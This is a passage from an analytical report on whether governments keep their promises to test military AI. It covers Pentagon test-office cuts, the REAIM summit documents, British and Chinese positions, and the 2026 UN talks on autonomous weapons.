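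The best evidence is about oversight. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. It concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify any that had. The audit covered all kinds of weapons, so it does not show how many AI systems lost an overseer.

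A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's effort to make AI lawful and trustworthy, and found problems with staffing and coordination. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the division in charge had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the working-level council meant to settle disputes had gone months without meeting. This matters for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with the Responsible AI plan of 2022. By April 2026, the department had completed 35 of that plan's 64 tasks.

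The push for speed does not explain the unfinished plan well, because the Pentagon seems to have fallen behind earlier. It had aimed to complete 56 percent of the tasks by fiscal 2024, but completing 35 of 64 put it just under 55 percent. Unless it undid finished work, it had already missed that target before Hegseth took office. The auditors also found that the department counted completed tasks without measuring whether its AI had become more trustworthy, so even a finished plan would have been weak evidence of good testing.

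Officials have come closest to admitting a change in conduct in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers the same audit. They acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines. This establishes a gap between rule and practice, but not that the gap was smaller in 2023.

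Failures in war seldom show that a test was missing. During the war in Iran, a US strike hit a school. An AI algorithm reportedly picked the target from outdated data, and the people who should have caught the mistake did not. If that account is right, the algorithm may have performed as it did in trials, and the fault lay in the data and the human review. Testing a system throughout its life, as promised, should catch outdated data, because that testing includes monitoring the inputs. The reports do not show whether anyone had skipped that monitoring, or whether the Pentagon had ever done it better.

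### How far rivalry explains the changes

Officials gave different reasons for different decisions. For the test office, Hegseth stressed savings and redundancy. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) describes a cost-cutting move that he expected to save $300 million a year. In his memorandum, he also cited the need to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", but a government can want weapons sooner without fearing that a rival will skip its tests. One that disliked bureaucracy and wanted to save money might have made the same cut even if it had no rival.

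In his June memorandum, Trump explicitly gives rivals' conduct as one reason to adopt military AI faster. He says that while bureaucracy slowed American officials, competitors were fielding military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He names no country, although China is the obvious candidate. This is most of the reasoning that leads rivals to lower their standards in response to each other. Trump believes that rivals are careless and that this has made them faster, and he concludes that his own side must speed up. He departs from that reasoning by still requiring testing, but whether the requirement matters in practice depends on how much time and money the testers get.

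The orders on defence against drones show another kind of pressure, which comes from the threat of drone attack. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the military in October 2026 to move faster on such defences, and quotes a spokesperson for the task force in charge as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A further memorandum, covered in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), aimed to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. Pledges about testing can do little about this kind of haste, because the drone threat would remain even if China promised to test every system for a year and kept its word.

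There is therefore decent evidence that officials cite rivalry as a reason for adopting AI faster, but weak evidence that it caused the cut to the test office. Officials may cite rivalry because it helps them sell faster adoption, and nothing they have published lets an outsider tell whether they believe what they say.

### The case that faster fielding keeps the promise

Officials maintain that speed and testing are compatible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" in the same list. Measure I of the Declaration can be read as consistent with this view, because it covers testing throughout a system's life but does not specify how much must happen before soldiers receive the system.

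Suppose the army gives the vehicle finder to one brigade after three months of trials. The soldiers still search the video by eye and record every truck the software misses. Engineers correct the software every two weeks and test each new version on footage they have held back. After a year, the army might know more about the system than it would have learned at a test range, because the data would include the enemy's real camouflage.

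The Pentagon's own specialists had been moving in this direction before Hegseth's cuts. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI during development asks testers to join a project at the start and keep evaluating as the design changes, instead of waiting for a series of formal trials. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) similarly reports that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated short rounds. GAO thought the same practice could make weapons testing better and faster.

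This is a good argument for the vehicle finder on a screen but a weaker one for the armed version, which may destroy a tractor before anyone can record an error. Measure I also covers the "entire" life cycle, including the months before fielding, so an army that left all its testing to the field would struggle to claim it had kept the promise.

The larger problem is that continuous testing requires more testers for as long as the system is in service. Someone independent has to read the brigade's error reports and have the authority to withdraw the software. The Pentagon has adopted the part of the method that gets equipment out early while cutting the office best placed to do the rest. If it rebuilt that capacity elsewhere, for example through the test range Trump wants, the officials' case would be much stronger.

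### Whether anyone appealed to the Declaration

It is unclear whether the current US administration supports the Declaration. Trump's June memorandum neither mentions it nor withdraws from it, but a domestic order would not normally do either. The Pentagon guidebook that lists the Declaration among key policies appeared a month after the change of president and probably reflects earlier work. The United States also declined to endorse the text of the 2026 REAIM summit, but that does not necessarily mean it has abandoned the Declaration.

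When the United States loosened its rules, the prominent objections drew on American law and policy. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut to the test office "reckless and damaging" and warned that the office could no longer oversee critical programmes properly. GAO measured the office against its legal duties and the Responsible AI effort against the Pentagon's own plan. The privacy group EPIC attacked the June memorandum over constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Arguments inside the Pentagon are not public, and a tester may have cited the Declaration there.

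American critics had little need of the Declaration, because a senator can already withhold money from an office that breaks a statute, and an auditor can compare a department with its own published targets. A sentence about "appropriate and rigorous" testing adds hardly anything to those powers. A pledge more plausibly strengthens a government's own testers where the ministry has few rules of its own for them to cite.

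### Britain's ambitions and its rules

Britain also endorsed the Declaration, and it has rules of its own. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Critics who call for stronger safeguards may therefore be objecting to how far the ministry applies and reports on its rules, as well as to what the rules contain.

In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026), Cole and Wilkinson describe a new government moving quickly on military AI. Its investment plan gives over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces put their commitments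 into practice. They argue that without such safeguards, rapid investment may undermine the security it is meant to provide.

Cole and Wilkinson take their evidence of harm from other countries' wars. They cite the school in Iran and a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 with no human involved. These cases show what can go wrong with military AI, but not that Britain has reduced any of its testing since 2023. Nor do they base their argument on a British failure.

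The Ukrainian agreement could improve British testing, because footage from the front contains the smoke, mud and camouflage that a training ground lacks. To get that benefit, the ministry would have to save some of the footage for trials instead of using it all to train models.

The pressure on Britain also comes largely from its allies. NATO members are trying to reach a new spending target, and Britain wants its forces to work closely with American ones. Cole and Wilkinson stress how far Britain relies on American technology, and they report worries in Westminster about an untrustworthy ally holding a "kill switch". This reliance also affects testing. Under measure F, Britain promised that its defence staff would be able to understand and audit the AI they use. They can do this for a system bought from an American supplier only if the supplier or the Pentagon shares its records, and those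 records will be only as good as the American testing that produced them.

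## The three REAIM summits and their documents

Britain also co-hosted the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series in The Hague in February 2023, and Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Commentators describe these countries as middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic influence but far less military weight than the United States or China. Each summit produced a document for governments to endorse. The documents became more specific about testing each time, but far fewer governments endorsed the 2026 one.

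### Why middle powers started the summits

The older talks in Geneva work by consensus and cover only autonomous weapons, so they leave out software like the vehicle finder. The Netherlands and South Korea wanted governments to discuss military AI more broadly, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore.

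Countries of this size probably also have a practical interest in such a forum. They buy some of their military AI abroad and may fight beside allies who use it, so they depend on testing done by others. Few other governments would adopt rules just because these countries had written them.

Hosting a summit outside the United Nations also let the organisers choose their guests. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that the Dutch did not invite Russia. It also describes how they presented a plan at the UN in 2022, consulted governments region by region and talked with industry. About 2,000 people came to The Hague. Researchers, companies and campaigners debated in some 25 public panels, while representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private on the second day.

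REAIM has very little organizational structure of its own. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts (UNIDIR, 2026). Before the Seoul summit, workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago let smaller states give their views. But the series continues only if a government volunteers to host the next summit, and for four months after A Coruña it was unclear whether any would.

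### Testing and legal review in the three documents

In one sentence of REAIM's Call to Action, governments in The Hague recognised that a military which adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its opponents, but also that "premature adoption" without enough research and testing could cause accidental harm. The planners who cut their test programme from a year to four months were weighing these two dangers. The only remedy in that paragraph is for states to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. Endorsing states did not promise to test anything, and the document does not mention legal reviews.

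Testing protocols first appear in REAIM (2024)'s Blueprint for Action. In paragraph 10, governments commit to "engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue" on measures that include "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols". This is a promise to discuss testing, so a state that fielded the vehicle finder with no trials could keep it by sending a diplomat to the next meeting. In paragraph 11, governments only "encourage" the development of legal review procedures. In paragraph 12, they stress that work on responsible AI does "not hamper" research, development and experimentation, which offers some reassurance to states that want to move quickly.

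RSIS welcomed the Blueprint as a step forward but complained that it gave no guidance on implementation and committed nobody to fund it. Spain took up that complaint as host of the next summit. It aimed to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to *Summit 2026*, a page from Spain's Foreign Ministry.

The result was REAIM's Pathways to Action, in which four paragraphs bear directly on testing and review:

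- **Paragraph 15** is about TEVV. States should write TEVV requirements into their policies, doctrines and procurement, certify systems "where appropriate", and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it.
- **Paragraph 16** is an instruction to "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, consistent with each state's legal obligations and national procedures.
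- **Paragraph 18** covers audit trails and documentation across a system's life, with mechanisms for reporting incidents.
- **Paragraph 23** lists confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They include sharing methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, visits to facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
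|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Dialogue on testing protocols | TEVV requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement |
| Legal review | Nothing | "Encourage" review procedures | "Conduct" reviews |
| Records | Nothing | More work on traceability | Audit trails and incident reporting |
| Sharing between states | Lessons and good practices | Lessons, good practices and information | Methods for legal review and risk assessment, where national security allows |
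| Human control of nuclear weapons | Nothing | "Especially crucial to maintain" | Nothing |

The trend towards more detail does not extend to nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's line on human control of nuclear weapons closely resembles one that American negotiators dropped from the Political Declaration in 2023. It adds that it does not prejudice "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which may have reassured governments that feared such a limit would make the weapons seem legitimate. The 2026 summit document omits the line.

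### One drone system under the 2026 document

If a state that endorsed the Pathways decides to buy the vehicle finder, its ministry should, under paragraph 15, include testing requirements in the purchase. This could help the testers a good deal, because the contract would set the trials before anyone is in a hurry to field the system, and the supplier would have to pay attention to them. It might also help outsiders, because governments seldom publish test results but many publish at least some of their tenders. A published tender without any testing requirement would be evidence that the state was not following paragraph 15.

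The ministry should also link the software to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". Measure I of the Political Declaration already ties testing to defined uses but does not mention procurement or certification.

The Pathways sets no minimum test, and its requirements for certification need only be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". A ministry that fears a rival will count early fielding among the benefits. It could then defend a four-month test programme as proportionate, just as it could call the programme "appropriate" under the Declaration.

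Paragraph 16 is firmer than its counterpart in the Declaration, which lists a legal review only as one example of an appropriate step. It also covers "means" of warfare, which on Buchan's reading would include the vehicle finder. But its reference to national procedures allows narrower practices, such as the American one. RSIS also points out that few countries have the staff to conduct reviews, and that AI is harder for a lawyer to define than a countable object such as a missile.

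If the software marked an ambulance as a target, somebody in the army should record and report it under paragraph 18, but the report could stay inside the ministry. Paragraph 23 would not change this, because states would share only methods, and only where they judge this consistent with national security. The paragraph does not name test methods, though the words "frameworks" and "guidelines" could cover them. A rival might usefully learn from such an exchange that an army holds back independent data for its trials, but would not learn whether the army had done so for this system.

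The document's wording slightly weakens all of this. Endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", from governments to universities, to do the things on the list. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report from A Coruña, calls the document a signed commitment, and most readers will take it as one. Strictly, though, a government that endorsed the Pathways and then conducted no legal reviews would not have broken a commitment, because the document only invites governments to conduct them.

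Neither RSIS nor UNIDIR names a military that changed its testing after endorsing any of the three documents. This is unsurprising for the first two, which called for little. The Pathways is only ten months old, a short time for a procurement rule to affect how soldiers receive equipment.

### What the Global Commission recommended

The Dutch government used the first summit to announce a Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM). Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, led its 17 commissioners. They included Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had questioned in The Hague whether talk of "responsible AI" could prevent unethical uses. Their report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), came out five months before the A Coruña summit. The title refers to building legal and ethical checks into a system from the start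 of development, so that soldiers do not inherit flaws they cannot fix.

The commissioners made five core recommendations. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counts two that governments took up in the Pathways. One was to anchor military AI in international law and ethical principles, and the other was for each state to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible, backed by training and rigorous TEVV.

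Governments left out the other three:

1. an agreement "at a legally binding level" that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons;
2. a permanent forum for states, companies and civil society to discuss military AI;
3. a central network of experts to help states that lack their own.

RSIS finds none of these omissions surprising, because new institutions cost money and nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That is a good explanation of why they would refuse a treaty, but not of why the Blueprint's much softer line on nuclear weapons, which the United States had endorsed in 2024, also disappeared. In the detailed text of their recommendation, the commissioners had also given governments the easier option of making national declarations instead of an international agreement.

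The Pathways weakened even the recommendation on testing. The commissioners wanted states to invest enough in TEVV for decision-makers to have as much confidence in an AI system as in a comparable system without AI. This standard is more useful than "robust" or "proportionate" because every army already has something to compare with. An official could ask whether the evidence for the vehicle finder was as good as the evidence for the last radar the army bought. If it was much worse, and the only excuse was a rival's progress, the army was probably cutting corners. Because learned systems fail less predictably, meeting the standard would often require more testing than the radar had.

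The commissioners were also more specific than the Pathways about records. They wanted audit trails to log the training and validation data, each software patch, the system's outputs and the points where a human intervened. An investigator could then establish which version of the vehicle finder marked the ambulance and whether anyone had tested that version. The Pathways includes audit trails but doesn't list what they should record. It also has no equivalent of the legal audits the commissioners proposed for systems already in service.

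The commissioners refer readers to JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, for more detail on auditing. Some of the international guidance therefore comes from national rules, as it does in the Political Declaration.

### Fewer endorsements

Sources give slightly different totals for each summit, partly because governments can endorse a document after the summit ends. For 2023, Just Security counted 57 endorsing states and GC REAIM counts 58. For 2024, GC REAIM gives 63, while press reports say about 60. In A Coruña, 35 states endorsed the Pathways on the closing day. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports that the number had reached 40 by late February and 45 by July.

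Attendance fell much less than endorsements did. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) reported that 96 countries had sent government representatives to Seoul, and 85 came to A Coruña. The 63 endorsements of the Blueprint equal about two-thirds of the countries represented in Seoul. In A Coruña, the 35 endorsements on the closing day equal 41 percent of the countries attending, and the later total of 45 equals 53 percent. So perhaps a third of the apparent drop in endorsements was due to slow paperwork, and the rest was a real decline.

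Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third document. The United States had endorsed the first two, and China had endorsed the first.

*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45 endorsing states. Several of them have a dangerous neighbour, but the neighbour is usually missing from the list. Ukraine appears without Russia, Pakistan without India, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. Greece and Turkey come closest to being a pair of rivals, and both belong to NATO. If a pledge is valuable because it reassures an opponent, hardly any endorsing state has received that reassurance from the opponent it worries about most. A pledge could still strengthen the position of testers inside these governments and help allies trust each other's equipment.

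### The reasons delegates gave

Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The summit took place amid worry that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. RSIS also cites disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

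The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. "Russia and China are moving very fast," he said. He thought this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly, and that the two "go hand-in-hand".

In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Reassurance would then be useless, because a state that knew its rival was testing for a full year would take the lead. Brekelmans probably meant something looser, since his government endorsed the Pathways anyway. President Trump used rivals' speed in June as an argument for adopting military AI faster. Brekelmans, a minister from one of REAIM's founding countries, had made the first half of the same argument in February,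 though the two differ over what else should follow from it. Development and responsible use go hand in hand only if funding for testing grows as fast as funding for new systems, and Brekelmans gave no figures for either.

### Whether the detail drove states away

One explanation for the drop is that powerful states will endorse a vague document but not a specific one. The sequence of documents and Afina's account both fit this explanation. If it is right, the prospects for testing pledges are poor, because governments with large AI programmes would refuse any promise detailed enough to restrain them.

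The American case supports this only in part. The Pathways called for little that was not already in American policy. A US directive required realistic tests and legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and the Political Declaration that the United States wrote in 2023 is about as detailed as the Pathways. But a month before the summit, the Department of War had listed testing among the "blockers" to remove, so a document that called for more testing requirements in procurement was probably unwelcome. The American retreat, however, began before anyone could have read the Pathways. Harjani writes that work on the Political Declaration paused when the administration changed at the start of 2025. Waldersee reports no official American reason for staying out of the 2026 document, and a general loss of interest in such commitments would explain the decision even if the United States had no objection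 to the details.

Other countries with capable armed forces accepted the detailed text, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, according to Spain's list. Austria is also on the list, although it declined to endorse the much vaguer Call to Action in 2023. A government that wants binding rules on autonomous weapons may find a specific text easier to support than a general one.

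Transatlantic disputes explain some of the absences better. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from the list. Their reasons are not public, but they rely heavily on American protection against Russia and may not have wanted to join a European initiative that the United States had turned down. They also have the most to lose if Russia fields AI first, so their absence also fits the theory that detailed commitments put off frightened governments.

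Neither theory explains why a country like Brunei, which endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, is not on the 2026 list. It has no obvious stake in Greenland and no large AI programme to protect. Spain was due to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS suspects that the delay to 2026 mattered. Governments seem to have lost momentum while they waited.

On this evidence, the quarrels, the change of government in Washington and the delay probably account for more of the drop than the wording does. But there are only three documents, and several things changed at once between the second and the third. It would be a better test if relations between the United States and Europe improved and Washington then had to decide whether to endorse a text as specific as the Pathways. If it still refused, the detail would be a much more likely cause.

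The organisers could try to win back signatures by returning to vaguer language, but that would be a poor way to restrain rivals. China and the United States both endorsed the Call to Action, and neither could infer from the other's endorsement that even one system would be tested.

### The fourth summit in Nairobi

Kenya announced in June 2026 that it would host the next summit, the first in Africa. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) quotes Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, as saying the summit will focus on "practical implementation" through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation. The first announcement gave the dates as 7 and 8 April 2027, but in October *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, from Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gave them as 14 and 15 April.

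Harjani would prefer the Nairobi summit to focus on working groups that write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent place for companies in the discussions, and regional meetings that help more states build expertise, rather than on a fourth document. He thinks TEVV suits REAIM because it is too technical for the UN General Assembly, where governments have also been discussing military AI since 2024.

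The idea of working groups comes from the Political Declaration, whose own group on testing has published no standard. A REAIM group would have some advantages. It could build on the commissioners' guidance on audit trails and comparable confidence, and it would not depend on one government's continued interest. It could also include companies, which often run the first tests and hold the training data. In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for such companies, with help from Microsoft and others.

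A short list of minimum tests for a system like the vehicle finder would be a modest result for a summit, and not every state attending would have to sign it. A ministry could copy the list into a contract the following month, and American and Chinese officials could read it whether or not their governments endorsed anything in Nairobi.

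## China's endorsements, refusals and preference for the United Nations

China has endorsed only one of the four main international texts on military AI since 2023. It accepted the Call to Action in The Hague, then declined to endorse the US-led Political Declaration, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña. Chinese officials have said little about these refusals but much more, mostly at the United Nations, about how countries should handle military AI. Foreign planners have to rely largely on those statements to judge whether China's army would finish testing a system before fielding it.

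### Beijing's own explanations

At the first summit, Chinese officials signed the Call to Action and recommended working through the UN, while the United States put forward its own framework, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. China's preference for the UN could explain why it declined the Political Declaration, which American officials wrote and launched outside the UN.

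A deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led China's delegation to Seoul in 2024. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that China was one of about 30 governments that attended but did not back the Blueprint. Asked about the summit the next day, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the delegation had explained China's principles. She pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023. Fox News noted that she did not say why China had declined the document. The state newspaper Global Times quoted her call for an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance" and complained that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal.

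Chinese officials do not seem to have given a public reason for declining the Pathways either. The closest thing to a general explanation is a position paper from December 2021, which predates all four texts. China submitted it to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. China's disarmament ambassador called it the country's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to Xinhua (2021).

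The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for a "universal international regime" with rules based on broad consensus and opposes "drawing ideological lines". American officials later drew this kind of line when they said that the values behind the Political Declaration set them apart from their "strategic competitors".

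### Outside guesses about China's motives

Analysts have suggested other reasons for China's refusals. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that observers suspect China wants to be free to bring AI into its military as fast as possible. American export controls have limited China's ability to make advanced chips, and the foundation thinks this makes Beijing wary of any framework that could slow it further. The foundation also suggests that China prefers UN forums to agreements it sees as Western-dominated, and may feel that it already has a large role in writing global rules.

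The first two guesses do not fit the Blueprint well. Its promise to keep discussing testing could hardly have delayed a Chinese system, although officials in Beijing may have worried about where the discussions would lead. India and Israel also attended and declined to endorse the Blueprint, and neither is competing with the United States for leadership in military AI.

The preference for UN forums is better supported as an explanation, because Chinese officials have stated it consistently since before the summits began. But it is also the explanation most flattering to China, and a government that wanted to avoid limits could use it as an excuse. What China has accepted at the UN is therefore better evidence than its officials' statements.

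### China's wording compared with measure I

China's 2021 position paper mostly lists things that "countries need to" do. China did not promise to do them itself, though ignoring its own advice would be awkward. The paper covers many of the same subjects as the Political Declaration.

| Subject | China's position paper (2021) | Political Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Enhance "capacities for the assessment, management and control of AI security" | "Appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of military AI, for its defined uses and throughout its life |
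| Early fielding | Avoid "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences | Nothing specific |
| Law | Ensure that new weapons comply with international law | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews |
| Dangerous systems | "Tiered and categorized regulation" | Senior officials oversee high-consequence applications |
| Stopping a system | Make efforts to ensure that people can suspend it "at any time" | Have appropriate safeguards, such as an off switch |
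| Rivalry | Refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" | Nothing |

Both governments want military AI to be secure and dependable, with trained operators and people who can be held responsible.

The two documents differ most on testing. Under measure I, a state should test each system for the job it will do. China's paper is about a country's general ability to assess AI, so a ministry could follow it by opening a good laboratory and still field the vehicle finder without testing it there. The paper does not tie testing to a defined use or call for retesting after an update. If an army cut a year of trials to four months, an American critic could at least ask whether the testing had been "rigorous", while a critic in Beijing would have to argue that the early fielding was "premature" and that the consequences might be serious.

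That second argument has some merit. The phrase "premature use" describes corner-cutting more directly than anything in the Declaration, and the line about absolute military advantage addresses one of the motives for it. China's wording on suspending a system is also somewhat firmer than the Declaration's. But China's paper does not explain how to recognise premature use, and measurable test requirements would be the natural way.

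China (2022) followed this with a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako describes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) how it separates weapons that states should ban from weapons they should regulate. A weapon belongs in the banned group only if it has all five of these features:

- it is lethal;
- it is fully autonomous, with no possibility of human intervention;
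- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it evolves in ways that nobody controls.

Mako considers this a remarkably narrow definition. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. If the vehicle finder controlled an armed drone and regularly mistook tractors for trucks, a working off switch would still keep the drone outside the ban. The drone would go into the regulated group, where China asks for "appropriate" human involvement. That word is as vague there as it is in the Declaration.

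China's later statements use much the same language. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged countries to be "prudent and responsible" and to keep weapons under human control. The ministry wrote of a "people-centered approach" in April 2025, and in October 2025 it wanted military AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". These phrases arguably imply testing, because an army needs tests to know whether a system is reliable, but they do not commit China to any particular amount of testing.

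### Military AI in the General Assembly

The UN has two tracks for these questions. In New York, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in 2024 and resolution 80/58 in 2025. Neither resolution legally binds states.

According to RSIS, these resolutions do not compete with the REAIM summits, although China's preference for the UN might suggest that they do. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions to bring some of the summits' ideas to more governments. Resolution 80/58 also called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the recent UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI. Like REAIM, the forum covers more than weapons, but it also includes Russia.

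Resolution 80/23, also from 2025, deals with the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, including China, the United States and Russia, either voted against it or abstained.

In November 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a draft resolution urging governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. It received 156 votes in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. China has long said that it supports a legally binding agreement on these weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature". Mako understands this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope, which lets China back a treaty in principle while the definitions remain in dispute.

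### Testing and legal review in the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the weapons convention, which China calls the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons. Any party can block a decision there. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met for 30 days to write elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's work would cover the vehicle finder only if the finder chose trucks for an armed drone to attack.

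The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 2025) is more precise about reviews than the Political Declaration. Under the draft, states "should" review a weapon's legality when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, and should review any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. New recognition software for the armed drone would therefore need a fresh review, but a new radio probably would not.

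The draft is about as loose on testing as measure I. It says states should test and evaluate their weapons, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", to understand what the weapons can and cannot do in their expected use. It does not require independent testers or set a pass mark, and an army might try to satisfy it largely with computer simulations.

The experts argued over this wording until the end. Early in 2026, some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. By August the draft again included such requirements. It also covered testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". ICRC (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, singled out that provision.

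The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after stopping the clock to finish that evening. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether the result was "Consensus Without Agreement". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

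The wording on legal reviews had changed from "should" to "must" by the last day. But Turkey said it understood "must" to reflect only the duties that each state already has, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading "must" does not oblige it to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires. The United States is also outside the Protocol and could take the same view. China is a party and already has to conduct these reviews, so the sentence does not add to its legal duties either.

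A week later the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for diplomats preparing the November review conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, he describes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that states can understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances. He did not mention testing by name, although it is hard to see how a state could reach that understanding without it.

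China's delegate welcomed the report, praised the Dutch chair and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. Russia welcomed it too, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

China did little public drafting that year. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five working papers for the 2026 talks, none of them from China. In a separate paper on the convention, China (2025) had called for a comprehensive review of how states implement it and a decision on "the way forward".

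### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. They agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

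Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" because it does not set out a clear path to a binding agreement. That is fair, although governments did at least agree to work on an instrument rather than just discuss the problem. Any rules on testing will come in 2028 at the earliest, and by then an army that updates its drones every few weeks will have fielded dozens of versions.

Few close observers had expected a treaty this year. In July, Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, had told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. Geiss thought countries broadly agreed that international humanitarian law applies, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. He did not list testing among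 these points.

### Whether China's absence makes the promises one-sided

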